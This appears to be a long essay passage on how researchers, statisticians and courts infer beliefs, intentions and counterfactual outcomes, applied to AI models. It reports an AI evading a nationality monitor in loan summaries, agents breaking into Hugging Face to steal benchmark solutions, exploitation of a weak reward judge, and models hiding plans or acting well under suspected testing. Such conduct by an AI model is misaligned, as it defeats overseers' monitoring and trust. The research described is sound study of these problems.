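Under a third approach, which Daniel Dennett made well known, a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. The system doesn't need any particular internal state. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt this view and accept that it leaves some questions without an answer. For example, someone who forgot his keycard believes he left it at home, but there may be no answer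 to whether he believes it is on the bed or in his coat pocket, if each belief would lead him to behave the same way.

These accounts can disagree about the same system. Suppose engineers store a language model's answers to a huge set of questions in a table, then replace the model with the table. The table gives the same answers, so someone who judges by behaviour alone would have to credit it with the same beliefs. But it only stores answers and has no internal marks for truth, so it fails Herrmann and Levinstein's test. Chalmers counts internal mechanisms as evidence but doesn't commit to a complete theory that would settle the case.

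A less fanciful example is a model that represents the truth about cities in one way and the truth about numbers in another. Herrmann and Levinstein would say that it has beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. It might behave no differently from a model that has one.

The disagreement matters less when a model gives the same answer however the question is worded, and acts on that answer. When the answer changes with the wording, Chalmers thinks the model appears to make different judgments at different times. "What does the model believe?" may then have a single answer only for a specified prompt, much as "Is the repository safe?" has one only for a specified period and limit.

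### Why nobody can confidently label an example of deception

Smith and colleagues want a detector for strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome. To test a detector, developers need examples of models that are deceiving and models that are not. In an ordinary withheld-answer test, the experimenters have the answers, but here the developers can't label their examples without knowing what each model believed and wanted, which is what the detector is supposed to help them find out.

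It can be hard to tell whether a model is following a strategy or a reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. To find out, researchers would have to see how it behaves when circumstances change.

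Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model intends to deceive. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent, and the US president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the documents were secure, and added stage directions in which the agent snapped to attention. MASK would count this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was trying to deceive anyone, since it seemed to treat the prompt as a writing exercise. When they asked it who would be most likely to write prompts like MASK's, it often named an AI safety researcher.

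A prompt can also change the belief that the researchers are relying on. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, so "I am Qwen" would be an honest mistake. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, which suggests that it wasn't just following instructions.

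Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these problems. They think each is useful but that none is enough:

| Workaround | What it offers | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements the model knows to be false, whatever its intent | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still have to know what the model believes |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive is usually clear evidence | Deception that the model doesn't write down gets the label "honest" |
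| Train a known belief into the model | Researchers choose the belief | They still have to check whether the model really holds it |
| Study deception that arises without prompting | Actions reveal more about beliefs than words do | There are more rival explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in these settings |
| Hope that detectors trained on simple cases also work on complex ones | This kind of generalisation has often worked in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without labelled complex cases |

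Their argument is weakest when models write out their plans. They accept that labels based on written reasoning are sound for current models, so developers can test a detector on deception that appears in that reasoning. But developers can't assume that the detector would also work on a model that had learned to keep its plans out of the text.

Smith and colleagues also explain why intentions are harder to infer in models than in animals. If we know any two of what an agent believes, what it wants and what it does, we can often work out the third. We can guess that a hungry dog wants food, then infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its desires, and in a plain conversation its words are the only actions we can use as evidence. Agents that use software tools, like those in the Hugging Face incident, provide more evidence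 because what they do with the tools can contradict what they say.

### Training a model to predict itself

In another approach, researchers first establish facts about a model by measuring its behavior or training a new habit into it. They then train the model to report some of these facts and test whether it can report others that it wasn't trained to report.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behavior. For example, they might ask a model what the second character of its reply would be if it were given the words "Near the summits of Mount" to continue. If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The researchers could check the prediction by giving the model those words in a separate conversation.

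A model might answer such questions well just by learning patterns from the training examples. So Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on new kinds of task. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

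They then trained GPT-4o on 1,000 examples of another model's behaviour. This training changed how GPT-4o acted but included no new questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The models' advantage in predicting themselves disappeared on some questions that matter more for honesty. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama. The models also failed to predict features of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating its next few words, which wouldn't work for a whole story.

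*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another possible explanation, that models with different training may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers compared models' judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models gave to sentences, and found that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The survey calls the overall evidence for privileged self-knowledge mixed.

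Some models can describe a new habit without any training in self-description. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models could then make statements such as "The code I write is insecure." *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this untrained ability unreliable and describes a way of training models to report habits they have learned. It uses a more varied set of habits than the method it builds on, and reports that the skill carries over to unfamiliar habits much more broadly. It remains to be tested whether the models are introspecting in the strict sense, by using knowledge that their training data couldn't supply.

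### Asking about a concept placed in the activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's models could report a state as it occurred. He asked a model about a word, such as "dust", recorded its activations, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the result to the model's activations during a different conversation, in which he told it that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

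A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it noticed something and identified the concept, and reported the intrusion before using the word itself. Otherwise, it might have inferred the intrusion from its own output. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain its reports.

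These rates make a report much more informative than the lack of one. Suppose there is an even chance that somebody has injected a concept. If the model doesn't report it, the chance falls only to

0.8 / (0.8 + 1) = 44%.

A model's report of an injected concept doesn't prove that one was injected, because 100 trials can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 3%. At that rate, if only one conversation in 100 contained an injected concept, about 94% of the model's reports would be false.

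Models that had only been pretrained did worse, with false alarms at least as common as successes. Opus 4.1's performance also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

In another experiment, closer to a question about intention, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model said it was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the reply, the model said it had meant to write the word. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to judge what it intended. It also shows that such a report can be false, since the model claimed to have chosen a word that Lindsey had inserted.

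### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to admit misconduct. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, it receives a further message prompting a confession. The model then reports which instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A second model scores the confession only for honesty and thoroughness, and the confession does not affect the reward for the original answer.

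In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, but the labels didn't match the actual word counts. It then reported in its confession that it had not followed the instruction.

OpenAI reports a "false negative" rate of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misconduct. This is the chance that the model breaks an instruction *and* doesn't confess, not the share of violations that go unconfessed. That share would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half of the tests, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

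In one experiment, a weak model supplied the rewards for both the main answers and the confessions. The main answers got worse as the model being trained learned to exploit this judge, but its confessions became more accurate, until it confessed to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince the judge.

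That is plausible when the confession is about something the judge can check, such as the number of words in a sentence, but less so when it is about a motive. If a model confessed that it had wanted to steal the answers to a benchmark, the judge could check whether that motive fitted its actions, but other motives might fit them equally well. Training would then reward whichever motive the judge found most believable.

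OpenAI says that almost all the missing confessions were due to confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous. But telling confusion from concealment requires knowing what the model believed, and Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet label such cases with confidence.

### From implanted states to natural ones

Suppose a model correctly describes 18 of 20 implanted habits that it was never trained to describe. This supports its account of an aim it picked up in ordinary training only if the same process produces both kinds of report, and it may not. An implanted habit might be easier for the model to detect than one that developed gradually, and a model that acquired an aim in training might have learned at the same time not to mention it.

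The best evidence for a shared process is that some reports change when the model does. When GPT-4o's behaviour changed in Binder and colleagues' experiment, its predictions partly changed to match, though nobody had trained it to describe the new behaviour. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed a model's hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and found that the model's reports changed with them. The study concludes that, before answering, the model processes information about its own state and regulates whether to express it. But the hidden states in these experiments were still injected by researchers.

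The strongest evidence against models' ability to report their own internal states comes from *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), in which researchers injected a state representing pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it in the activations where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, the model reported pain at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched control tests. Perfect reports after training therefore don't show that the model could report the state beforehand, or that it can report other states it hasn't been trained to name.

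Models also leave out ordinary influences when they explain their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson reported something similar in people in 1977. Participants in experiments confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real ones.

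*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking directly whether a model uses the same internal computation to make a decision and to explain it. This test doesn't require anyone to know whether the explanation is correct. In the models the paper studied, faithful reports appeared long after the models had become good at the decisions, and then improved suddenly. A model may therefore perform a task well without being able to explain how.

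Developers could in principle apply this test to agents such as those that broke into Hugging Face. If the computation behind the break-in also shaped an agent's explanation, the agent would be doing more than guessing at its motives from the logs. But the explanation could still be a lie, because an agent hiding its aim has to take that aim into account in what it says.

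## Judging answers to counterfactual questions

An explanation of what an agent did usually implies something about what it would have done in other circumstances. If OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal a benchmark's solutions, they presumably wouldn't have done so had they known the solutions were somewhere else. Checking this means answering a counterfactual question, like the one about whether Challis would have recognised Neptune with an up-to-date star map.

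### One outcome per case

Statisticians describe such questions in terms of potential outcomes. Let *Y*(1) be 1 if Challis recognises the planet when he has the new map and 0 if he doesn't, and let *Y*(0) be the same without the map. The effect of the map on Challis is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). He searched without the map and missed the planet, so *Y*(0) = 0, but nobody can observe *Y*(1). We can never observe both potential outcomes for the same case, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls the fundamental problem of causal inference.

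Holland describes two ways round the problem. One is to assume that the same thing would respond the same way at another time. When I flick a switch and the light comes on, I conclude that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment ago. I would be less sure if the light had been going on and off by itself. The other is to estimate an average over many cases. If some observatories have the new map and others don't, the difference in their success rates estimates the map's average effect, as long as the two groups are otherwise alike. Holland points out that both rest on assumptions that nobody can test. The average also can't show what Challis himself would have done.

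### Whether the missing outcome has a value

Using this notation requires assuming that *Y*(1) has a value even though Challis never had the map. Philosophers disagree about this, and their usual example is a fair coin that nobody tosses. Robert Stalnaker held that either the coin would have landed heads if somebody had tossed it, or it would not have. David Lewis held that both statements can be false.

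Both philosophers consider the possible situations most similar to ours in which somebody tosses the coin. Lewis counts "it would have landed heads" as true only if the coin lands heads in all of them. It lands heads in some and tails in others, so neither "would" statement is true. Stalnaker doesn't allow ties for the most similar situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, he treats apparent ties as vagueness about what counts as similar. Some ways of removing the vagueness make "heads" true, and all the others make "tails" true.

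The probabilities people assign seem to favour Stalnaker's view. Most people say there is a 50% probability that the coin would have landed heads, and the same for tails. The two statements can't both be true, so their probabilities add up to a 100% probability that one of them is true. If both were plainly false, as Lewis thought, it would be hard to explain why anyone gives them 50% each.

Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, object by imagining 100 identical coins that nobody tosses. If Stalnaker's principle reflects real facts, it might be a fact that the first coin would have landed tails and the second heads, although nothing about the coins or the rest of the world explains the difference. They also doubt the linguistic evidence for the principle. "I don't think Sam is at home" sounds equivalent to "I think Sam is not at home", but a person can have no opinion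 about where Sam is.

The dispute matters less to a grader if the model answers with a probability. Both sides can accept that a coin, if tossed, would have had a 50% chance of landing heads. A label of "heads" would be false on Lewis's view, and on Stalnaker's nothing would justify choosing it over "tails". The question about Challis may have a yes-or-no answer if his habits and equipment determined the outcome, but only a probability if the outcome depended on chance.

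### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to answer a counterfactual question from a model in which equations and background conditions together fix every outcome. Here is a small model with invented numbers. An astronomer recognises the planet if he has the new map (*M* = 1) and promptly compares it with what he sees (*C* = 1), or if he notices without any map that the object is a disc and not a point (*D* = 1). In all other cases he misses it. Suppose that 60% of astronomers would make the comparison and 20% would notice the disc, and that the two habits are unrelated. The steps for Challis are:

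1. Infer the background conditions from what happened. He missed the planet, so *D* = 0. Since he had no map, his failure is no evidence about *C*, which keeps its probability of 60%.
2. Change the cause. Remove whatever determined that he had no map and set *M* = 1, leaving everything else alone.
3. Predict the result. With *M* = 1 and *D* = 0, he recognises the planet only if *C* = 1, so the probability is 60%.

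For an unknown astronomer with the map, the probability would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 68%. The figure for Challis is lower because his actual failure rules out one way of succeeding.

The answer's accuracy depends on the model. If astronomers who compare maps carefully are also more likely to notice discs, Challis's failure is also evidence that he was less careful, and the probability falls below 60%. Historians could test the model against other searches for planets, but several models might fit those searches equally well and give different probabilities for Challis.

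### What a trial reveals about one patient

Data from a large randomised trial can leave open what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. In one example, 30% of patients who take a drug develop a rash, compared with 10% of those who don't. One patient took the drug and has a rash. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that she would not have had the rash without the drug.

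Every patient belongs to one of four types, and at least two different mixtures of types would produce the trial's results:

| Type of patient | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rash with or without the drug | 10% | 0% |
| Rash only with the drug | 20% | 30% |
| Rash only without the drug | 0% | 10% |
| No rash either way | 70% | 60% |
| Total with a rash if everyone takes the drug | 30% | 30% |
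| Total with a rash if nobody takes it | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of necessity | 20/30 = 2/3 | 30/30 = 1 |

These mixtures are the two extremes. Let *a* be the share of patients who would have a rash with or without the drug. Since 30% have a rash with the drug, 30% − *a* have one only because of the drug. The share *a* can't be negative, and it can't exceed 10%, the share who have a rash without the drug. So between 20% and 30% of patients get a rash only because of the drug, and the probability of necessity lies between two thirds and 1.

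A trial with a million more patients would measure the 10% and the 30% more precisely but still wouldn't distinguish the two mixtures, because both predict exactly those figures. Tian and Pearl show that the bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without a further assumption or a different kind of data. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves a similar result for causes and effects that can take more than two values.

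If we assume that the drug never prevents a rash, there are no patients of the third type and only the first mixture remains, so the probability is exactly two thirds. The trial can't establish this assumption, because a drug that prevents some rashes and causes more would give the same totals.

Measuring other characteristics of the patients can narrow the bounds, as Kuroki's *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (2012) shows. Suppose half of the patients carry a certain gene. Among carriers, the drug raises the risk of a rash from 0% to 60%, and among the others it lowers the risk from 20% to 0%. The average risks are still 10% without the drug and 30% with it, but we know that every patient who had a rash after taking the drug would not have had one without it.

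Records of what people chose for themselves can also add information. In an invented lawsuit from Tian and Pearl, a man chose to take a drug and died. A randomised trial found 16 deaths per 1,000 patients with the drug and 14 without it, so the drug looks almost harmless. In records of 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who didn't. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken it. The patients who avoided the drug already account for all 28 deaths, so none of those who took it would have died without it. The drug therefore killed both of the patients who took it and died.

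This result is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the trial's untreated group had 15 deaths per 1,000 instead of 14, the expected number of deaths without the drug would be 30. Both of the drug takers who died might then have died anyway, and the lower bound would fall from 1 to 0. The argument also requires the trial and the records to describe the same population.

When nobody can run a trial, researchers look for a natural experiment, in which circumstances expose some people and not others almost at random. If a printer had sent the new star maps to observatories in alphabetical order, the observatories still waiting would make a good comparison group. This assumes that an observatory's place in the alphabet has nothing to do with how good it is at finding planets. Even if that is true, the comparison gives an average effect, and the effect in any single case can still only be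 bounded.

### Forecasts about options that nobody takes

Decision-makers can also ask for forecasts before they choose. Suppose officials must choose between plan A and plan B, and they ask an expert how likely each is to succeed. They will adopt the plan with the higher forecast and pay her according to the Brier score. They can pay only for her forecast about the plan they adopt, because they never see how the other plan would have turned out.

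The expert thinks that A has a 50% chance of success and B has 10%. If she reports this, the officials choose A and her expected payment is 0.75. If she reports 0% for A and 10% for B, they choose B and her expected payment is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. Her expected payment is higher if she steers them to the worse plan, because its failure is easier to predict and nobody tests her false forecast about A. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) makes the general point that an ordinary proper scoring rule does not ensure honest forecasts when only one option gets tried.

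The same problem affects decision markets, a term the economist Robin Hanson introduced for markets in which people bet on what will happen if a decision-maker takes each option. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains a remedy. The decision-maker chooses at random, giving every option some chance, and divides the payment for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. If the officials choose A nine times in ten, they multiply the expert's score by 10/9 when they choose A and by 10 when they choose B. Her expected payment is the sum of her expected scores for both plans, which is 0.75 + 0.91 = 1.66 if she is honest. Reporting 0% for A would reduce it to 0.50 + 0.91 = 1.41, even if her report changed the officials' odds of choosing each plan.

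To keep the experts honest, the officials must sometimes adopt a plan they expect to fail. They can do this less often by giving such plans a smaller chance of selection, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small probabilities lead to highly variable payments and large possible losses. For a plan with a 1% chance of selection, they would have to multiply the score by 100. An expert who stands to profit from one of the plans needs further incentives, which *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) tries to supply.

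Even honest forecasts of what would follow a decision can mislead when the decision depends on information the forecasters lack. Forecasters might be asked, for example, how likely a leak at Onkalo is if the government suspends burials there next year. The government would be most likely to suspend burials after discovering a flaw, so forecasters would expect more leaks with a suspension than without one, even if suspending burials doesn't cause leaks. Deciding by lottery would avoid this selection bias, because a suspension would no longer be a sign that someone had found a flaw. But few governments would run such a lottery, and it is too late to hold one to decide whether Challis gets a map.

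### Replaying a simulated world

In a simulation, researchers can observe both the actual and the counterfactual outcome. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced a programme on counterfactual forecasting in 2017. Analysts who review a failure often conclude that a different method would have prevented it, but according to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, little research had tested whether such conclusions are accurate. The programme therefore had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. IARPA later reported that FOCUS had helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly, but gave no accuracy figures.

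Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* describes a team in an IARPA tournament that considered questions such as what would have happened if Hitler had been born a girl. A good record in simulations is some reason to trust a forecaster's answer to such a question, but only if the skills that work in simulations also work on twentieth-century Europe.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses the strategy game Freeciv to test language models. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts what will happen later. To score a counterfactual question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy run. In one test they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury.

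Lee and colleagues report a small positive average "intervention gain" for all nine models they compared, but another result is harder to interpret. When they gave Claude Opus 4.5 a question with a condition that changed nothing, its Brier score was 0.165, almost the same as its usual 0.169. With the real change of government, its score was 0.360, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The model evidently responded to the condition and not just to the word "if", but that doesn't show that it responded correctly. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations. Across 30 models, skill at ordinary forecasts about the game correlated at 0.43 with skill at real-world forecasting. Nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for counterfactual questions, because the real-world answers are missing.

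### Running a language model again

Answers to counterfactual questions about a language model are easier to judge, because developers can give the same model the same prompt with one thing changed. Holland's first solution requires that neither the timing of a test nor earlier tests affect the response. Both conditions are doubtful for people, because they age and remember earlier tests. They hold for a stored model if its weights stay the same and it carries no memory between conversations.

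Chance still affects the result, since models usually choose each fragment of text partly at random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore warns against treating a single run as conclusive. Agents are also harder to re-run than chatbots. To replay the Hugging Face incident, investigators would have to reload the agents and rebuild the systems they were interacting with.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that finds odd behaviour in a model's replies and looks for the cause by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma model had to explain a short program containing a random-number function whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 when the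 system renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

This is strong evidence that the names mislead Gemma. For one particular run with the mistake, Tian and Pearl's bounds again limit the probability that the names were necessary for it. If we treat the two rates as exact, that probability is between (26 − 1)/26 = 96% and 100%. The interval is narrow because the edit removed nearly all of the mistakes. If an edit only halved them, to 13 in 30 runs, the interval would be 50% to about 65%. The upper limit would be lower because only 17 of the 30 edited runs would be free of the mistake, so the names could have been necessary for at most 17 of the original 26 mistakes.

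### Whether explanations predict behaviour

Re-running also gives researchers a way to test a model's explanations. If a model really decided for the reason it gives, that reason should help someone predict its answers to similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two characteristics. Other models saw the answer to the first case and predicted the answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of errors that the explanation removes:

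(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the score is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%. The models' explanations scored between 11% and 37%, so they contained information about how the models decide. But between 5% and 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight and explained that, when the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men.

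An explanation that people find convincing can also be less accurate. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer to a question about it would change. Larger models succeeded more often. When prompted with rationales, the models made smaller edits that better matched the evidence people would pick out, but those edits changed the models' answers less often.

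The evidence conflicts on whether models have special access to their own reasons. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. They take this as a sign of self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour, and each learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself. Both results could be right. Two models may give the same answer for different reasons, and each may describe the reasons that would influence its own answer. A model's explanation would then fit its own behaviour best, even without introspection. Karvonen and colleagues also gave both models the same training data about the behaviour in question, which may have made up for any lack of special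 access.

They also tested tools that read activations, including the activation oracles that had uncovered planted secrets. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits no better with any of the three tools than from the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's descriptions included an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. A planted secret is easier to spot because it shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt.

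Anyone who can run the edited prompt doesn't need a tool or an explanation to predict the result, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. They chose such cases because the answers were available, and their negative result is a bad sign for harder cases. Suppose a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested but never writes this down. No single phrase in the prompt contains the suspicion, so researchers can't just delete it. If they rewrite the prompt to seem more realistic and the model then misbehaves, the cause could be the loss of suspicion or anything else they changed.

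## How courts and investigators establish past events and states of mind

Courts have to decide what people did and what they meant to do, even though they can't replay the past. English judges have disagreed about whether a court can determine a person's thoughts. In 1477 Chief Justice Brian held that no court can try a man's thoughts, because "the devil himself knoweth not the thought of man". But in the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), Lord Justice Bowen called a man's state of mind "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", though he added that it is very difficult to prove.

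Even the English law that came closest to punishing thought relied on outward signs. The Treason Act of 1351 made it a crime to "compass or imagine" the king's death, but only if an open deed revealed the thought. In 1660, at the trial of the men responsible for executing Charles I, the Solicitor-General argued that the treason was the intention behind the killing, and that the killing was evidence of that intention.

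### Inferring intent from conduct

In *Edgington*, a company's directors invited the public to lend it money. They stated in the prospectus that the loan was for improving the buildings, buying horses and vans, and developing the supply of fish. A lender who lost his money sued them for deceit.

The judges worked out the directors' real purpose from the company's finances. The company owed £5,000 to its bank, another £5,000 on a second mortgage, and large sums to tradesmen. It also had to pay £3,500 in instalments on its main mortgage, or the lender would call in the whole debt. The directors had considered these finances at the meeting that adopted the prospectus, and their answers under cross-examination left the judges in no doubt that the directors wanted the money to pay debts.

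The lender also complained that the prospectus was misleading about the company's mortgages. Bowen agreed, but he found no proof that the directors had been dishonest about them. On the purpose of the loan, the judges described the directors' state of mind differently. Lord Justice Fry concluded that they knew the statement was false. Bowen found only that they had been so reckless that the law counted it as fraud. Either finding was enough for the lender to win, so the court never had to settle which was true.

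The court also had to decide what had been in the lender's mind. He admitted that he would not have lent the money if he hadn't also believed, wrongly, that the loan gave him a claim on the company's property. The judges held that this didn't matter as long as the false statement was one of his reasons for lending.

Lord Herschell, who had represented the lender as a barrister, later considered a similar question about belief as a judge. Alexi's *The Evidence of Fraud* quotes him as saying that a man's mere assertion that he believed his own statement does not prove that he did. If he had no reasonable grounds for the belief, a court may conclude that he is lying about having held it. But Herschell warned against confusing evidence of fraud with fraud itself, since people can sincerely believe things for bad reasons.

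Suppose a warehouse burns down and a prosecutor has to prove that the owner set the fire to destroy it. The owner had doubled his insurance, which suggests a motive. He had moved some paintings out the day before, which looks like preparation. He also lied to the police, saying he had been in another town. Each fact has a possible innocent explanation. He may have lied to hide an affair, for example. The case against him depends on how likely all the innocent explanations are to be true together.

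Foreseeable results are evidence of intent too, because people usually mean to do what they can see will happen. *Criminal intent in nineteenth-century England* describes how intent came to distinguish the most serious crimes, especially violent ones, during that century. This made it more important whether a court could presume intent. In 1960 the House of Lords came close to allowing this, in the case of a driver who killed a policeman clinging to his car. Parliament responded in 1967 with a law under which a jury must consider all the evidence and doesn't have to infer that someone intended a result just because it was natural and probable. In 1979 the US Supreme Court similarly ruled that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts.

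### A threshold for convicting

A criminal court convicts only if the evidence proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Courts rarely express this as a number, but we can derive one from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If *p* is the probability of guilt, the expected cost of convicting is 10(1 − *p*) and the expected cost of acquitting is *p*. Convicting is the better choice when

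10(1 − *p*) < *p*, or *p* > 10/11,

which is about 91%. In most civil cases a mistake is about equally bad for either side, so the threshold is 50%.

Verdicts are poor labels for what happened, because a defendant who is 85% likely to be guilty and one who is 5% likely to be guilty are both acquitted. A model trained on verdicts would learn to predict what prosecutors can prove in court.

### Two witnesses, or one witness twice

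To see how evidence can reach the threshold, suppose that the odds that the warehouse owner started the fire are 1 to 8 before any witness speaks. Two neighbours then testify that they saw him that night with a can of petrol. Each is ten times as likely to say this if he started the fire as if he didn't. If their evidence is independent, the odds become

1/8 × 10 × 10 = 12.5,

or a probability of 93%, which is enough to convict.

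But if the second neighbour is only repeating what the first one told him, his testimony adds nothing. The odds are then 1/8 × 10 = 1.25, a probability of about 56%. That might satisfy a civil court but falls far short of the criminal threshold.

Witnesses who have never spoken to each other can still share a source of error. Suppose both neighbours looked down the same dark street. If the owner was there, each had an 80% chance of recognising him. If he wasn't, the first had an 8% chance of mistaking someone else for him, and if the first made that mistake, the second had a 50% chance of making it too. The second testimony therefore multiplies the odds that the owner was there by only 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which brings them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

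Some legal rules require corroboration, meaning support from a separate source. For example, US courts can't convict anyone of treason without either a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same overt act. Such a rule protects the accused only to the extent that the second witness could have contradicted the first.

### Testing a story

Courts also try to make false stories harder to maintain. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders accuse her of meeting a lover under a tree. Daniel asks them separately which tree it was, and they name different ones. They had agreed on their accusation but hadn't prepared for that question.

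Penalties for perjury discourage lying only if there is some chance of exposure. Suppose a lie would win a witness £10,000, but if the court discovers it he gains nothing and has to pay a £50,000 fine. Lying is financially worthwhile for him if the chance of discovery is below one in six. The chance could well be higher than that if he lies about where he was, because a camera or another person may have seen him, but it is often lower if he lies about what he was thinking.

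Interviewers can detect lies more accurately by holding back evidence. In a 2006 experiment, Maria Hartwig and colleagues had 82 police trainees each interview a student. Half of the students had stolen a wallet as part of the experiment, and all the trainees had evidence that their suspect had been near it. The researchers had taught half of the trainees to ask for the suspect's full account before revealing this evidence. An innocent person has no reason to hide having been near the wallet, but a guilty one who doesn't know about the evidence is likely to deny it or avoid mentioning it. The trainees taught this method were 85% accurate at judging whether their suspect was lying, compared with 56% for the others.

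This was a withheld-answer test, since the researchers knew who had taken the wallet. The technique also depends on having evidence to hold back. An interviewer who could question Adams and Challis about September 1845 would learn more by not mentioning the note in Adams's papers. But if a suspect's account of his motive fits everything the interviewer knows, the interviewer has no contrary evidence to confront him with.

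### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts face similar questions, usually without being able to cross-examine anyone. Richards Heuer of the CIA developed a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it. This should stop analysts from collecting support for their favourite explanation, because evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help them choose one.

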